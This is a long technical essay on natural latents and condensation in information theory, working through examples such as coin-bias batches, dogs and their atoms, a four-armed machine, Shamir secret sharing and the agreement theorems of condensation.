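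Merging flips into larger batches removes most of the error, but half a bit remains because the bias lies on a continuous scale. Suppose instead that the coin is one of two kinds, landing heads either 30% or 70% of the time. A single flip leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which kind it is, 25 flips leave 0.07 bits, and 100 flips leave less than 0.001. Since the flips are independent given the kind of coin, the kind can be made as close to an exact natural latent as desired by using large enough batches.

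With single flips, such a latent requires a heavily biased coin. A commenter under *$500 Bounty Problem* tried a coin that lands heads with probability either k or 1 − k, and found that using which of the two biases the coin has as the latent does better than using a constant only when k is below about 0.08 or above about 0.92.

### How precisely should the bias be known?

*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* says that either of two batches of 1,000 die rolls gives the bias "to reasonable precision". The choice of precision matters a good deal. Another commenter under *$500 Bounty Problem* imagines 32 coins, labelled in order of bias with five-digit binary numbers. Someone picks one coin and tosses it in two runs of 200. Either run will usually reveal the first digit of the label, which shows whether the coin favours heads or tails. Either run reveals little about the last digit,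 because neighbouring coins produce similar numbers of heads.

Dropping the later digits therefore improves redundancy. But it worsens mediation, as noted in a reply, because the dropped digits explained some of the resemblance between the two runs. To see the size of this trade-off, we can return to a coin of any bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. We divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and let the latent be the interval that contains the bias. The latent then has finitely many values, so the ordinary redundancy error H(Λ | Xi) applies again.

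| Number of parts | Entropy of the latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a constant) | 0 bits | 3.88 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2.93 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2.03 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.20 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.54 bits | 0.51 bits |

With 16 parts, the two errors are about equal, and each is close to the half bit that the unrounded bias had under the stochastic test. Larger batches let the latent hold more detail about the coin, but they don't bring it closer to being exactly natural. With batches of 4,000 flips, for example, 32 parts give almost the same two errors, and the latent holds one more bit of detail. If the number of parts stays at 16, the redundancy error shrinks as the batches grow, but the mediation error increases because the batches share more detail that the rounded bias omits.

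*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* works out the best trade-off between unexplained shared information and redundancy error for two variables with a joint normal distribution. It allows latents that contain randomness. When the correlation is 0.8, leaving 7% of the shared information unexplained cuts the redundancy error by 40%. But as the correlation approaches 1, the best compromise still leaves both errors at about 0.21 bits, and they vanish only when the two variables become identical.

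Making a latent more precise can also worsen mediation. Suppose we replace the bias with the total number of heads in both batches. Given this total, the number of heads in the first batch determines the number in the second. The total therefore creates a dependence between the batches, and its mediation error is about 5.1 bits, which is worse than the constant's 3.88. Wentworth and Lorell give the same warning about the observed frequencies of die rolls, because those frequencies and all the rolls but one determine the last roll. They say that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this difference between the bias and the observed average.

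### Why batches give better bounds

Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping die rolls into two batches because their error bound grows with the number of observables, which makes it "quite poor" for 1,000 separate rolls.

The majority outcome of 1,000 coin flips shows how larger batches can make a latent appear. Weak redundancy measures how uncertain the majority is when one flip is missing. The missing flip matters only if the other 999 contain exactly 499 heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the error is 0.001 bits. But a bound that adds up this error for all 1,000 flips comes to 1 bit, which is worthless because the majority has only 1 bit of entropy. If the flips form two batches of 500, either batch alone leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority. The two errors add up to 0.08 bits, which is a useful guarantee.

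A better bound lets us prove more. The gain is large for the majority but limited for the bias, because each of the two batches still has half a bit of redundancy error.

### Dogs in random sets

General properties of dogs raise the same problem as the bias of a coin. The earlier example, in which each dog was enough to show what dogs are like, was a simplification. A dog that has lost a leg doesn't show that dogs usually have four. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use large random sets of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the observables. Any set of that size gives a good estimate of how many legs dogs have, how tall they are and how much both vary.

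In a discussion of their earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell note that only the statistical average has to be stable, while any one sample can vary a lot. If every single dog had to reveal the latent, the latent would have to be more like a universal generalisation. So the choice between single dogs and sets of dogs is partly a choice between the concept of what is true of every dog and the concept of what dogs are usually like.

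The half-bit limit applies here too. Each average that can take any value on a scale has a redundancy error of about half a bit between two equally large sets, so a latent of 1,000 unrelated averages would have an error of about 500 bits. That might still be a small fraction of the information the sets contain about dogs. Batches help because each dog carries a little evidence by itself, while a single atom of a dog may carry none.

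The sets should be random because sorting the observables can remove some or all of the latent. Suppose there are only two breeds, terriers and greyhounds, and their typical leg lengths are independent. If both sets contain a mixture, we can estimate both typical leg lengths from either set, and the natural latent is approximately that pair of lengths. But if one set holds all the terriers and the other all the greyhounds, the sets are independent and the latent is trivial. The same thing happened with the newspaper reports when someone sorted them by match. Real breeds have much in common, so sorting them would leave a latent, but it would omit whatever is peculiar to a breed.

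Sorted sets satisfy the conditions for a natural latent just as well as random sets do, but with a different latent. Sorting even has an advantage, because it keeps close relatives in the same set, where their resemblance can't interfere with mediation. Randomly dividing every dog in a town would put many littermates in different sets, though drawing two small samples from a very large population mostly avoids this.

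The choice of batches doesn't matter for coin flips because the flips are *exchangeable*, which means that swapping any two of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any two separate batches of 1,000 flips therefore have the same joint distribution as any other two. A commenter under *$500 Bounty Problem* points to the large literature, going back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, on how symmetries of this kind lead to models in which the observations are independent given a latent. But dogs are exchangeable only to someone who can't tell the breeds apart, because for anyone else, swapping a terrier with a greyhound changes what to expect.

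One could argue instead that nearly all divisions are well mixed. If someone randomly splits 1,000 terriers and 1,000 greyhounds into two equal sets, each set will be between 45% and 55% terriers more than 99.99% of the time, so the sets will almost always support the same latent. This stability is real, but it depends on treating every division as equally likely, and on having already decided that these 2,000 animals belong together and that each counts as one unit.

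The best justification I can find in the example itself is that most people meet dogs in a roughly random mixture.

If two people have each seen a few hundred dogs of many breeds, their sets are already mixed without anyone choosing how to divide the dogs. But this depends partly on how people come across dogs. If a terrier breeder and a greyhound breeder had each seen only their own animals, their shared knowledge of dogs would be limited to what the two breeds have in common.

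## What happens when no small part reveals the whole?

The atoms of a single dog are a harder case than large batches of dogs. A commenter on the post where Wentworth and Lorell discuss dogs asked how a natural latent could connect a dog to its atoms. The exact state of one atom doesn't help distinguish a dog from a cat or an elephant, because an atom in any of the three could be in that state. "This is a dog" therefore fails strong redundancy almost completely.

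Larger pieces often reveal the whole, since a head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough to identify a dog. The commenter's more difficult example is a nanomachine in which every atom has a specific place. One appendage might be in the same position whether the machine is extracting resources or travelling, so perhaps no small piece reveals what the machine is doing.

*Synergistic information* is information that a set of variables carries together but that no variable in the set carries alone. The two coins in the earlier example carry this kind of information about the note.

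*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a synergistic variable to be independent of any selection that leaves out at least one of the underlying variables. In one of its examples, eight adjacent cells are switched on in a 100 by 100 grid, and the synergistic variable is the shape they make. But the shape meets only the looser definition, because one cell reveals almost nothing about it, while half the grid shows the whole shape nearly half the time. Similarly, Ruthenis accepts that "a dog" isn't synergistic over all of a dog's atoms, because a small part of them can be enough to identify it as a dog.

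### A machine with four arms

A small machine with four arms, each either up or down, illustrates the difficulty. Arms 1 and 2 form one pair, and arms 3 and 4 form another. The arms in each pair match when the machine is travelling and differ when it is extracting. Three fair coin tosses determine the mode and the positions of arms 1 and 3. Each arm has 250 atoms, and each atom shows whether its arm is up or down.

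All the atoms in arm 1 together reveal nothing about the mode, and neither do all the atoms in arms 1 and 3, which make up half the machine. But one atom from arm 1 and one from arm 2 together reveal the mode completely, as do any three atoms from three different arms.

The mode also fails mediation between the atoms. Expanding the formula for the mediation error gives:

error of Λ = error of a constant + I(X1, ..., Xn; Λ) − [I(X1; Λ) + ... + I(Xn; Λ)]

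A latent therefore mediates better than a constant only if the amounts that the single observables reveal about it add up to more than the observables reveal together. If no single observable reveals anything about the latent, those amounts add up to zero, and the latent mediates worse than a constant. For the 1,000 atoms, a constant has an error of 1,000 − 3 = 997 bits and the mode has an error of 998 bits. The mode's error is one bit larger because the positions of arms 1 and 2 are independent when the mode is unknown, but each can be predicted from the other once the mode is known.

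A real dog is a less extreme case. As the commenter notes, a point near the edge of a box of fixed size is more likely to contain flesh if the animal inside is an elephant. Such small amounts of information can add up. A 20 kg dog has about 2 × 10^27 atoms, so an average of only 5 × 10^−28 bits per atom would make the sum in brackets 1 bit. But "dog" would still be a very poor mediator between atoms, because neighbouring atoms in a bone have much in common that "dog" doesn't explain.

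### Recognising a dog from 2% of its atoms

Wentworth agreed in his reply that strong redundancy is too strict a condition here. He thought weak redundancy was too lenient, since a dog remains recognisable after losing far more than one atom. He wanted a condition in between, for example that most random subsets of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. He hoped to prove that, given such a latent, the probabilities of the atoms split into some simple form, with an error that shrinks as the required percentage gets smaller.

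The commenter had considered the same idea and saw several difficulties. One is that random atoms are a poor sample of a dog, because a connected piece containing DNA identifies the dog with far fewer atoms. Similarly, a short continuous passage from a book reveals its topic better than the same number of letters picked at random. But taking connected pieces requires knowing which variables are near one another, and the list of variables alone doesn't provide that information.

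The necessary size also depends on where the sample comes from. A robot's memory may reveal its type when a much larger piece of a limb does not. Similarly, a reader can learn more about a book's topic from its chapter titles than from an anecdote of the same length.

Scattered atoms can reveal the nanomachine's mode better than connected ones. In the four-armed machine, a connected piece of 250 atoms can reveal nothing about the mode, while 20 atoms picked at random fail to reveal it only about three times in a million. The mode easily passes a test on random subsets of 2% of the atoms, even though its mediation error is 998 bits.

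Wentworth pointed out that XOR-like constructions defeat the simple form of his condition. One can encode information so that any 2% of the variables reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing. He added that this requires variables with exponentially large entropy, so the claim might still hold if their size were reasonably limited.

### A secret in 1,000 shares

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that does the same thing with small variables. It divides a secret into shares and sets a threshold, so that any group of shares that meets the threshold reveals the secret and any smaller group reveals nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the secret can be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line, but a single share leaves every crossing height possible.

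For a threshold of 20, the line becomes a polynomial with 20 coefficients:

p(x) = s + c1x + c2x² + ... + c19x^19

The secret s is the constant term of a polynomial p, the other 19 coefficients are random, and share number i is p(i). All arithmetic is modulo 1,009, keeping only the remainder after division by 1,009. Because 1,009 is prime, any 20 shares determine the whole polynomial. With only 19 shares, exactly one polynomial fits each possible secret, so all 1,009 secrets remain equally likely.

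In Shamir's scheme with 1,000 shares, 20 shares are 2% of the total, and each share carries log2 1,009, or about 9.98 bits. The size of a share grows only with the logarithm of the number of shares, so a million shares would need about 20 bits each. Wentworth's remark about enormous variables is therefore wrong for this scheme. It holds for a more direct construction, in which every group of 20 observables receives its own 20 random pieces whose XOR is the secret. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 such groups, and each observable belongs to 2% of them, so even a one-bit secret would require about 7 × 10^39 bits per observable.

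The secret's mediation error is about 9,789 bits. Each share is still completely uncertain once the secret is known, so the 1,000 separate entropies add up to 1,000 × 9.98 bits. But given the secret, the 19 remaining coefficients determine all the shares, so their joint entropy is only 19 × 9.98 bits. The error is the difference, 981 × 9.98 bits.

| Latent | Entropy | Mediation error | Uncertainty after one share | Uncertainty after any 20 shares |
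| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0 bits | 9,779 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The secret | 10 bits | 9,789 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| The whole polynomial | 200 bits | 0 bits | 190 bits | 0 bits |

The example refutes the claim that a latent must come close to mediating if every subset containing 2% of the observables determines it. It doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the secret doesn't mediate between the separate shares and so isn't a natural latent over them. It also doesn't show that dogs or nanomachines encode anything this way.

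It also does not rule out a narrower version of the condition, in which the latent has to include everything that all 2% subsets reveal. Any 20 shares reveal the whole polynomial, and the polynomial is an exact mediator, although it is no shorter than a full description of the shares. But what passes depends on the percentage. If the threshold is 30 shares and the test still uses 20, only a constant passes, and it leaves about 9,679 bits unexplained. Raising the test to 3% makes the polynomial pass again.

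Grouping has the same abrupt effect. Sorting the original 1,000 shares into batches of 20 makes the polynomial an exact natural latent, even under strong redundancy, because each batch determines it. With batches of 10, any two batches are independent, so only a constant satisfies strong redundancy, and no natural latent exists under that condition. With coin flips, by contrast, evidence about the bias builds up gradually as the batches grow.

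### Would a limit on the size of the variables help?

Wentworth's proposed limit doesn't help if the condition concerns *most* random subsets, as he first stated it. Suppose someone tosses 20 fair coins and keeps the first result as the secret. Each of 1,000 observables is a single bit, the XOR of a random selection of the 20 results. Everyone knows which coins went into each observable.

On average, ten randomly chosen observables (1% of them) reveal nothing about the secret more than 99.9% of the time, while 30 (3%) reveal all of it more than 99.9% of the time, even though no variable could be smaller. The secret's mediation error is typically 981 bits, compared with 980 for a constant.

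A limit on size might still help if it were combined with an assumption about how the variables interact. Natural objects rarely spread information so evenly that pieces below some size reveal nothing, and a theorem could perhaps exclude such cases by requiring small pieces to carry some evidence. But the four-armed machine shows that this requirement would also exclude the nanomachine, which the condition was meant to include.

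### Recordings over time

The commenter suggested replacing the atoms with whole snapshots. In a three-dimensional video of a dog, every frame shows that the animal is a dog, so the redundancy condition is no longer a problem. But the commenter found this unsatisfying, because many concepts seem to describe how a thing's parts fit together at one moment.

The snapshots also have to be taken the right amount of time apart. If the four-armed machine's mode stays the same between two snapshots but new coin tosses reset arms 1 and 3, the mode is the exact natural latent between the snapshots. If the snapshots are so close together that no arm has moved, the latent is the machine's whole 3-bit state. If they are far enough apart that the mode changes one time in ten, the second snapshot contains only a noisy copy of the mode, and there is no exact natural latent.

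No time gap between frames of a single dog quite isolates what makes it a dog. Frames a second apart share the dog's posture, and frames a day apart still share its colouring and any missing leg, so the latent is closer to "this particular dog" than to "a dog". Finding what dogs have in common would require recordings of different dogs, and someone would again have to decide which animals to include.

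### Building up level by level

Another proposal is to find latents over the smallest parts, use those latents as new observables, and repeat the process at each higher level. The commenter hoped that each level would supply the sizes and neighbourhoods needed for the next, so nobody would have to choose them.

In the four-armed machine, this works for one step. Atoms in the same arm always agree, and atoms from any two arms are independent. We can therefore tell from the probabilities alone which atoms belong together, and each arm's position is an exact natural latent over its atoms.

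The next step has no such guide. The positions of any three arms are independent, and together they determine the fourth. Under strong redundancy, the four separate positions have no natural latent, but each way of pairing the arms produces one:

| Pairs of arms | Natural latent |
| --- | --- |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Whether arms 1 and 2 match (the mode) |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | Whether arms 1 and 3 match |
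| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | Whether arms 1 and 4 match |

Each latent is exact and carries 1 bit, and any two are independent. No renumbering of the arms changes the probabilities of their positions, so those probabilities give no reason to prefer the mode. Someone who cares about the mode needs another reason to pair arm 1 with arm 2.

Ruthenis develops the level-by-level approach furthest. He proposes that "this is a dog" is a natural latent over features such as DNA, skull shape and the sounds the animal makes. Each feature is partly synergistic over smaller parts, but any one of them reveals the kind of animal. He admits that the same problem recurs one level down, because the DNA string has the same relation to its atoms as the dog has to its own.

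He also notes that the features identify a dog only within a limited range of possibilities. A dog's head isn't enough if the object could be a statue or an artificial chimera, but once we know that it is an ordinary animal, either the head or the DNA is enough. The redundancy of a latent can therefore depend on what the modeller has assumed about the object, even when the division into parts stays the same.

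Ruthenis's procedure tries every grouping instead of choosing one. For every subset of the variables, it defines a synergistic variable and adds it to the pool. It then looks for information that members of the pool have in common, and removes duplicates. This deals with Shamir's shares, because every group of 20 yields the same secret and the procedure combines these copies into one variable. But it would have to examine 3.4 × 10^41 groups of 20 to find all the copies. Ruthenis accepts that a practical version would need some shortcut for deciding which groupings to try, so it would still have to choose among them.

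For the four arm positions, the procedure keeps all three latents in the table and the four positions themselves, which makes seven one-bit variables for a system with only 3 bits of entropy. Ruthenis describes the same overcounting for two independent bits and their XOR, where his method uses 3 bits to describe 2. He wants the shortest possible description, so he calls this an "unsolved fatal problem/small inconvenience". He suggests that synergistic variables may describe the probability distribution itself rather than a particular outcome, in which case the extra bits wouldn't be duplicates, but he presents this idea as recent and possibly confused.

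His procedure resembles *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information that several variables carry into unique, redundant and synergistic amounts. That theory avoids the overcounting by calculating these amounts without constructing variables to represent them. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure redundancy among many variables. A commenter under Ruthenis's post mentions a recent result that seems to rule out a general decomposition with no negative amounts. Another commenter suggests ignoring synergy, as a related theory called condensation does. Ruthenis doubts that this would be productive, because he considers synergy a major feature of reality.

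All of this assumes a given set of variables. In *Research Agenda*, which introduces the series, Ruthenis treats finding that set as a separate problem. A glider in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, is a pattern that moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells contains it for long. Learning such a pattern requires many examples of it, which can't be collected without already being able to recognise it. The agenda describes work on dividing raw data into suitable examples as "basically greenfield", and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, which covers this problem, is short because Ruthenis hadn't yet worked on it much.

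Building upwards can still produce concepts that no single level contains. The set of individual dogs and cats in the earlier example has no natural latent. But if we treat the general properties of dogs as one observable and those of cats as another, what the two kinds have in common could be a natural latent between them. A commenter makes this argument about tree species. It works only if someone has already sorted the individuals into species.

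### Listing the subsets that reveal the latent

A more flexible proposal is to list which subsets of the observables must each determine the latent. For strong redundancy, the list contains each observable on its own. For weak redundancy, it contains every set that leaves out just one observable. For the mode of the four-armed machine, the list could be {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

The *redundancy lattice*, a structure from partial information decomposition, arranges such lists of subsets by how strict they are. The commenter who proposed using it prefers lists with more and smaller subsets, since both mean the latent is easier to recover. The subsets may overlap. They can also differ in size, which suits the example of a dog, because its DNA is more informative than its stomach. A latent found this way could also become a new observable, as in the level-by-level approach.

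Every latent computed from the observables has some list that fits it. If the list for "dog" is every set of atoms from which someone could recognise a dog, it describes the concept without explaining why anyone should have it. In the four-armed machine, the list for the mode is {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the list for whether arms 1 and 3 match is {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both lists contain two pairs, so preferring more subsets or smaller ones can't decide between them.

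Suppose we keep the usual mediation condition and no observable appears in every subset on the list. Whichever observable we leave out, at least one listed subset is still complete, so the remaining observables determine the latent, which is weak redundancy. Given any mediator, the observables vary independently, and changing them one at a time never changes the latent, so the mediator determines the latent. All exact latents that satisfy mediation and some list of this kind therefore carry the same information, even if their lists differ.

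For the four arms, that latent is the whole 3-bit state. The mode can't qualify under any list because it doesn't make the separate arms independent. It becomes a natural latent only if mediation applies between the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which still requires choosing a grouping.

Even this guarantee fails if one observable appears in every listed subset. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are independent and the list is {X1, X2} and {X2, X3}. Either subset determines X2, but a constant doesn't, even though it is a mediator because the observables are independent.

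The list of subsets is less arbitrary in a setting the same commenter suggests, where several agents observe different but overlapping sets of variables and each subset is what one agent sees. If one agent sees arms 1 and 2 and another sees arms 3 and 4, the mode is exactly what both can work out. If they swap arms 2 and 3, neither can work out the mode, but both know whether arms 1 and 3 match.

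## Can latents be defined without choosing one grouping in advance?

Firs have needles and cones, and acacias have neither. A latent that can be recovered from any single tree must leave out such features, so it can't explain why firs resemble one another. Suppose trees 1 and 2 are firs and trees 3 and 4 are acacias. Let the fair bit T stand for what all four trees share, F for what only the firs share, and C for what only the acacias share. Each tree also has one bit of its own, so a fir is (T, F, own bit). Any redundant latent must be a function of T, and T has a mediation error of 2 bits, one from F and one from C. The four trees therefore have no natural latent.

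The commenter who wrote about tree species suggested finding a latent for each species and then a latent over those latents. Here the fir latent is (T, F), the acacia latent is (T, C), and T is the natural latent between the two. The commenter expected that repeating this step would give latents for plants, living organisms and physical objects.

This remedy works only if someone has already sorted the trees by species. Wentworth answered a similar charge of circularity by pointing to clustering algorithms, which compute each cluster's typical features from its members and each item's membership from those features. These are two different equations, and usually only a few solutions satisfy both. He accepted that choosing which features to measure is a separate problem.

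*Condensation*, a theory that Sam Eisenstat set out in a 2025 paper, doesn't require choosing a grouping of the variables in advance. It uses latents for every subset of the variables at once and scores how well those latents are arranged.

### Filing information where it is needed

Condensation starts from a list of *given variables*, X1 to Xn, which serve as the observables. A model can attach a latent to every non-empty subset of them, though most of these latents are usually constants. Y(S), the latent for a subset S, is meant to hold the information that the variables in S share with one another but not with the rest. The one requirement is that, for each Xi, the latents for all the subsets containing Xi must together determine Xi.

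Abram Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, compares the links between latents and given variables to a card catalogue. Someone asks about a set Q of the given variables, and a librarian fetches every book whose card lists at least one of them. The score is the amount of text fetched, in bits:

score(Q) = Σ H(Y(S) | the latents for all larger subsets that contain S)

The sum runs over every S that overlaps Q. Anyone who fetches the book for S also fetches the books for the larger subsets that contain S, so the book for S needn't repeat anything in them. The fetched books must be enough to work out the answer, so the score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in Q. If the score equals that minimum for every Q, the condensation is *perfect*.

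*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about two words takes 4 bits. The two words together carry only 3 bits, because they share a topic. Attaching the topic to all three words, and one further bit to each word, makes it possible to answer every question with the minimum number of bits. If the topic is attached only to words 2 and 3, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, and a question about words 1 and 2 again takes 4 bits.

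The same scoring works on the two newspapers and two matches, where reports 1 and 2 give the result A and reports 3 and 4 give the result B. The table shows the scores for four questions, in bits.

| How the model files the results | Report 1 | Reports 1 and 2 | Reports 1 and 3 | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each report separately | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both results attached to all four reports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
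| A attached to reports 1 and 2, B to reports 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest possible cost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The third model reaches the minimum for all 15 possible questions. It recovers A for the first pair and B for the second, although nobody specified which reports belong together. Filing a result too narrowly creates extra copies, and filing it too widely makes people asking about one match read the other's result.

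The score also identifies the tree species without any prior sorting. T is assigned to all four trees, F to the two firs, and C to the two acacias, and each tree keeps its own bit. Answering a question about one fir takes 3 bits, which is exactly the fir's entropy.

### When two good models must agree

The central theorem of condensation is that two perfect models of the same given variables must have corresponding latents. The proof uses the argument for the uniqueness of natural latents.

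Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation. Call all the latents that Alice attaches to subsets containing both X1 and X2 her bundle. X1 alone determines this bundle. Answering a question about X1 requires reading the whole bundle, and in a perfect condensation the latents read for that question have a combined code length of only H(X1), so they can't contain anything that X1 doesn't determine. For the same reason, X2 alone determines the bundle.

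In Bob's model, X1 depends only on the latents for subsets that contain X1, and X2 only on those for subsets that contain X2. A perfect score also implies that these two collections are independent given the latents they share, which make up Bob's bundle for X1 and X2. Alice's bundle is a function of each collection alone, so it is independent of itself given Bob's bundle. Bob's bundle therefore determines Alice's, and the reverse holds by symmetry. The proof extends to subsets of three or more variables by adding one variable at a time.

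The theorem matches bundles of latents, so individual latents can still differ. In the tree example, Alice might attach F to the two firs, while Bob attaches a bit that records whether F equals T. Neither bit alone determines the other, but Alice and Bob both also have T, so each can work out the other's bit. The newspaper example doesn't allow this difference, because no higher-level latent lies above the two results. Any perfect model must attach A, or a relabelling of it, to reports 1 and 2.

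Most real models aren't perfect. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) restates a more general result, the objectivity theorem, which bounds how uncertain one model's latents remain once some of the other model's latents are known. The bound adds up two kinds of error. The first, which corresponds to redundancy error, is how poorly the given variables reveal the first model's latents. The second, which corresponds to mediation error, is how far the second model's collections are from independence given their common part.

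Perfect condensation is a demanding condition because every given variable must reveal every latent attached to it. A dog that has lost a leg would violate it. Eisenstat therefore proposes *almost perfect condensation*, which only requires each latent to be approximately recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the variables attached to it. This resembles Wentworth's idea of recognising a dog from 2% of its atoms, but adds a form of mediation, which the secret in Shamir's scheme lacked.

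In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of two die rolls. Each die has its own unknown bias and contributes to many observations. The biases are the latents, and each is attached to the observations that involve its die. One sum gives little information about either die's bias, but many sums together give a lot. The example works if no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of observations. Eisenstat calls latents that meet this condition *well-separated*.

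How closely two almost perfect models correspond depends on this separation. If both are well separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one model should still follow from a small number in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without a proof, and says he would like examples that are less artificial.

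A random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps up or down at random, shows the weakest kind of agreement. One modeller records the walker's position about halfway through, then about halfway through each half, and so on. Another does the same but cuts the walk at slightly different times. Neither list is more correct. The positions in one list need not match any in the other, but a few positions from one list are enough to predict any given position in the other fairly well.

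The relaxed theory also introduces a new choice of rule for judging how much a set of variables reveals. Counting the variables works poorly for the shape of a coloured region, because a hundred neighbouring points reveal less about it than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat lets the modeller use a different rule, such as requiring every point of the region to lie near a measured one. He admits that the theory doesn't explain where such a rule comes from, and would prefer one that was itself approximately unique.

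### How natural latents fit into a condensation

A condensation contains natural latents for many groupings. If we divide the given variables of a perfect condensation into two blocks, the latents attached to subsets with variables in both blocks together form the natural latent between the blocks. Each block determines these latents, because every one of them is attached to a variable in each block. Given these latents, the blocks are independent, because each block then depends only on latents attached only to its own variables.

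This explains why, for each of the seven ways of sorting the newspaper reports into two piles, the natural latent consists of the results that have a report in both piles. A single condensation, in which A belongs to reports 1 and 2 and B to reports 3 and 4, gives the natural latent for all seven. People who sort the reports differently may have different natural latents, but they can all use this condensation.

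Two researchers worked out the formal relation between the theories in 2026. They showed that for any subset of the given variables, the latents attached to more than one of its members together form a weakly redundant natural latent. If one variable is left out, each of these latents can still be recovered from another variable. For the four newspaper reports, the natural latent is A and B together, the same unhelpful copy of everything that weak redundancy gave before. Condensation improves on this by keeping A and B separate and recording which reports each belongs to.

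The latent also satisfies strong redundancy if everything the variables share is attached to all of them. The trees don't meet this condition because of F and C. If only T linked the trees, T would be a natural latent over all four.

Conversely, any natural latent that satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's strong condition gives a condensation. This condensation assigns the natural latent to the whole set of variables and each variable's own details to that variable alone. If the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, every question requires at most 2ε more information than its minimum. The uniqueness of natural latents is then the special case of the agreement theorem for condensation with only one shared latent.

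### The coins and the note again

Some distributions, such as that of the two coins and the note, have no good condensation. In a perfect condensation, a latent attached to two of these variables would have to be a function of each. Any two of them are independent, so such a latent must be constant. Each variable must then be stored separately, so answering a question about all three takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2.

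One alternative is to compute the note from the coins. The model attaches each coin's result to that coin and to the note. Every question now takes the minimum number of bits except one about the note alone, which takes 2 bits instead of 1. Two similar models compute one of the coins instead of the note.

Each of these four models wastes 1 bit on a single question. Which one uses the fewest bits on average depends on how often people ask each question. When a perfect condensation exists, these frequencies don't matter, because it uses the fewest possible bits for every question. Here none exists, so the choice of latents depends on the frequencies, as it earlier depended on the grouping.

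The four-armed machine raises the same difficulty. Condensation recovers each arm's position from its atoms, so it finds the arms without a grouping chosen in advance. But the four positions, like the coins and the note, have no perfect condensation, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the pairing of arms that corresponds to the machine's mode over the other two pairings.

### What the agents still have to share

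Agents who use condensation have to agree on the given variables, much as Wentworth and Lorell require agreement on the observables, but they don't have to agree on a grouping. Demski describes both theories as attempts to derive shared abstract concepts from agreement about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The agents have to agree that these variables exist, but not on every question about them. He compares the given variables to a set of queries the model has to serve.

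Merging given variables keeps a perfect condensation perfect, but it can combine separate latents into one. If we treat the two reports in the first newspaper as a single given variable, A is attached to that newspaper and report 2, and B to that newspaper and report 4, so the results remain separate. If we also merge the second newspaper's reports, the two remaining given variables share one latent of 2 bits, and the model no longer distinguishes the results of the two matches.

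If we merge the reports by match instead, the two new variables share nothing. A and B still appear in the model, but each is a detail of only one variable, like a purple stroke in the art project.

Condensation still works after some splits that destroy a natural latent. Splitting Alice's picture into its green and purple strokes left the three observables with no natural latent, but they still have a perfect condensation. In it, Alice's green stroke and Bob's picture share a latent for the green stroke's position, and each purple stroke remains a private detail.

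Other splits make a perfect condensation impossible. The coins and the note have one if any two of them form a single given variable, but none exists once that variable is split. The condensation's shared latent is the natural latent for that grouping, so agents who merge different pairs still end up with unrelated concepts, even though they all have perfect scores.

The size of the given variables also matters for biased coins. For the coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with the kind of coin as the latent, answering a question requires more information than the minimum. The excess is exactly the uncertainty about the kind of coin that remains after seeing the flips the question is about. It is large for a single flip, but negligible for every question if each given variable is a batch of 100 flips.

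An algorithmic version of condensation, which stores actual strings instead of random variables, makes batches necessary for a different reason. A string can't be shorter than one bit, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the string for a single flip. Demski notes that joining several flips into each given variable makes the example work, but he calls this "an unfortunate blemish in the theory". *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes the same dilemma for random bits of which 70% are ones. The model either ignores the 70% or divides the bits into small groups, which makes it do poorly on questions about only a few bits. Demski would prefer symbols whose lengths can be fractions of a bit, which would remove the need for groups, but he hasn't fully worked out how.

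Kirchner faced the choice of given variables when working with real text. He used the condensation score to test whether features from language models captured information shared between word positions. On 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, one method found a feature for "once upon a time there was a", which concerns all eight positions. On random stretches of web text, each 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each token separately.

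Web text is presumably full of shared structure, but the third token of one random stretch has no particular relation to the third token of another. Kirchner suggests that phrases or clauses might work better as given variables, and notes that he chose to use positions without the theory requiring it. He also hasn't tested the agreement theorem itself, which would mean checking whether two separately trained sets of features have the same concepts attached to the same positions.

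### Starting from outcomes instead of variables

Scott Garrabrant's *finite factored sets*, introduced in 2021, start with a set of possible outcomes, before any variables are chosen. A variable is any way of sorting the outcomes into classes. The two matches have four possible outcomes, and "who won the first match?" sorts them into two classes of two. Reports 1 and 2 sort the outcomes identically, so they are the same variable. A merged pair of reports also sorts the outcomes, so it is a variable just as a single report is.

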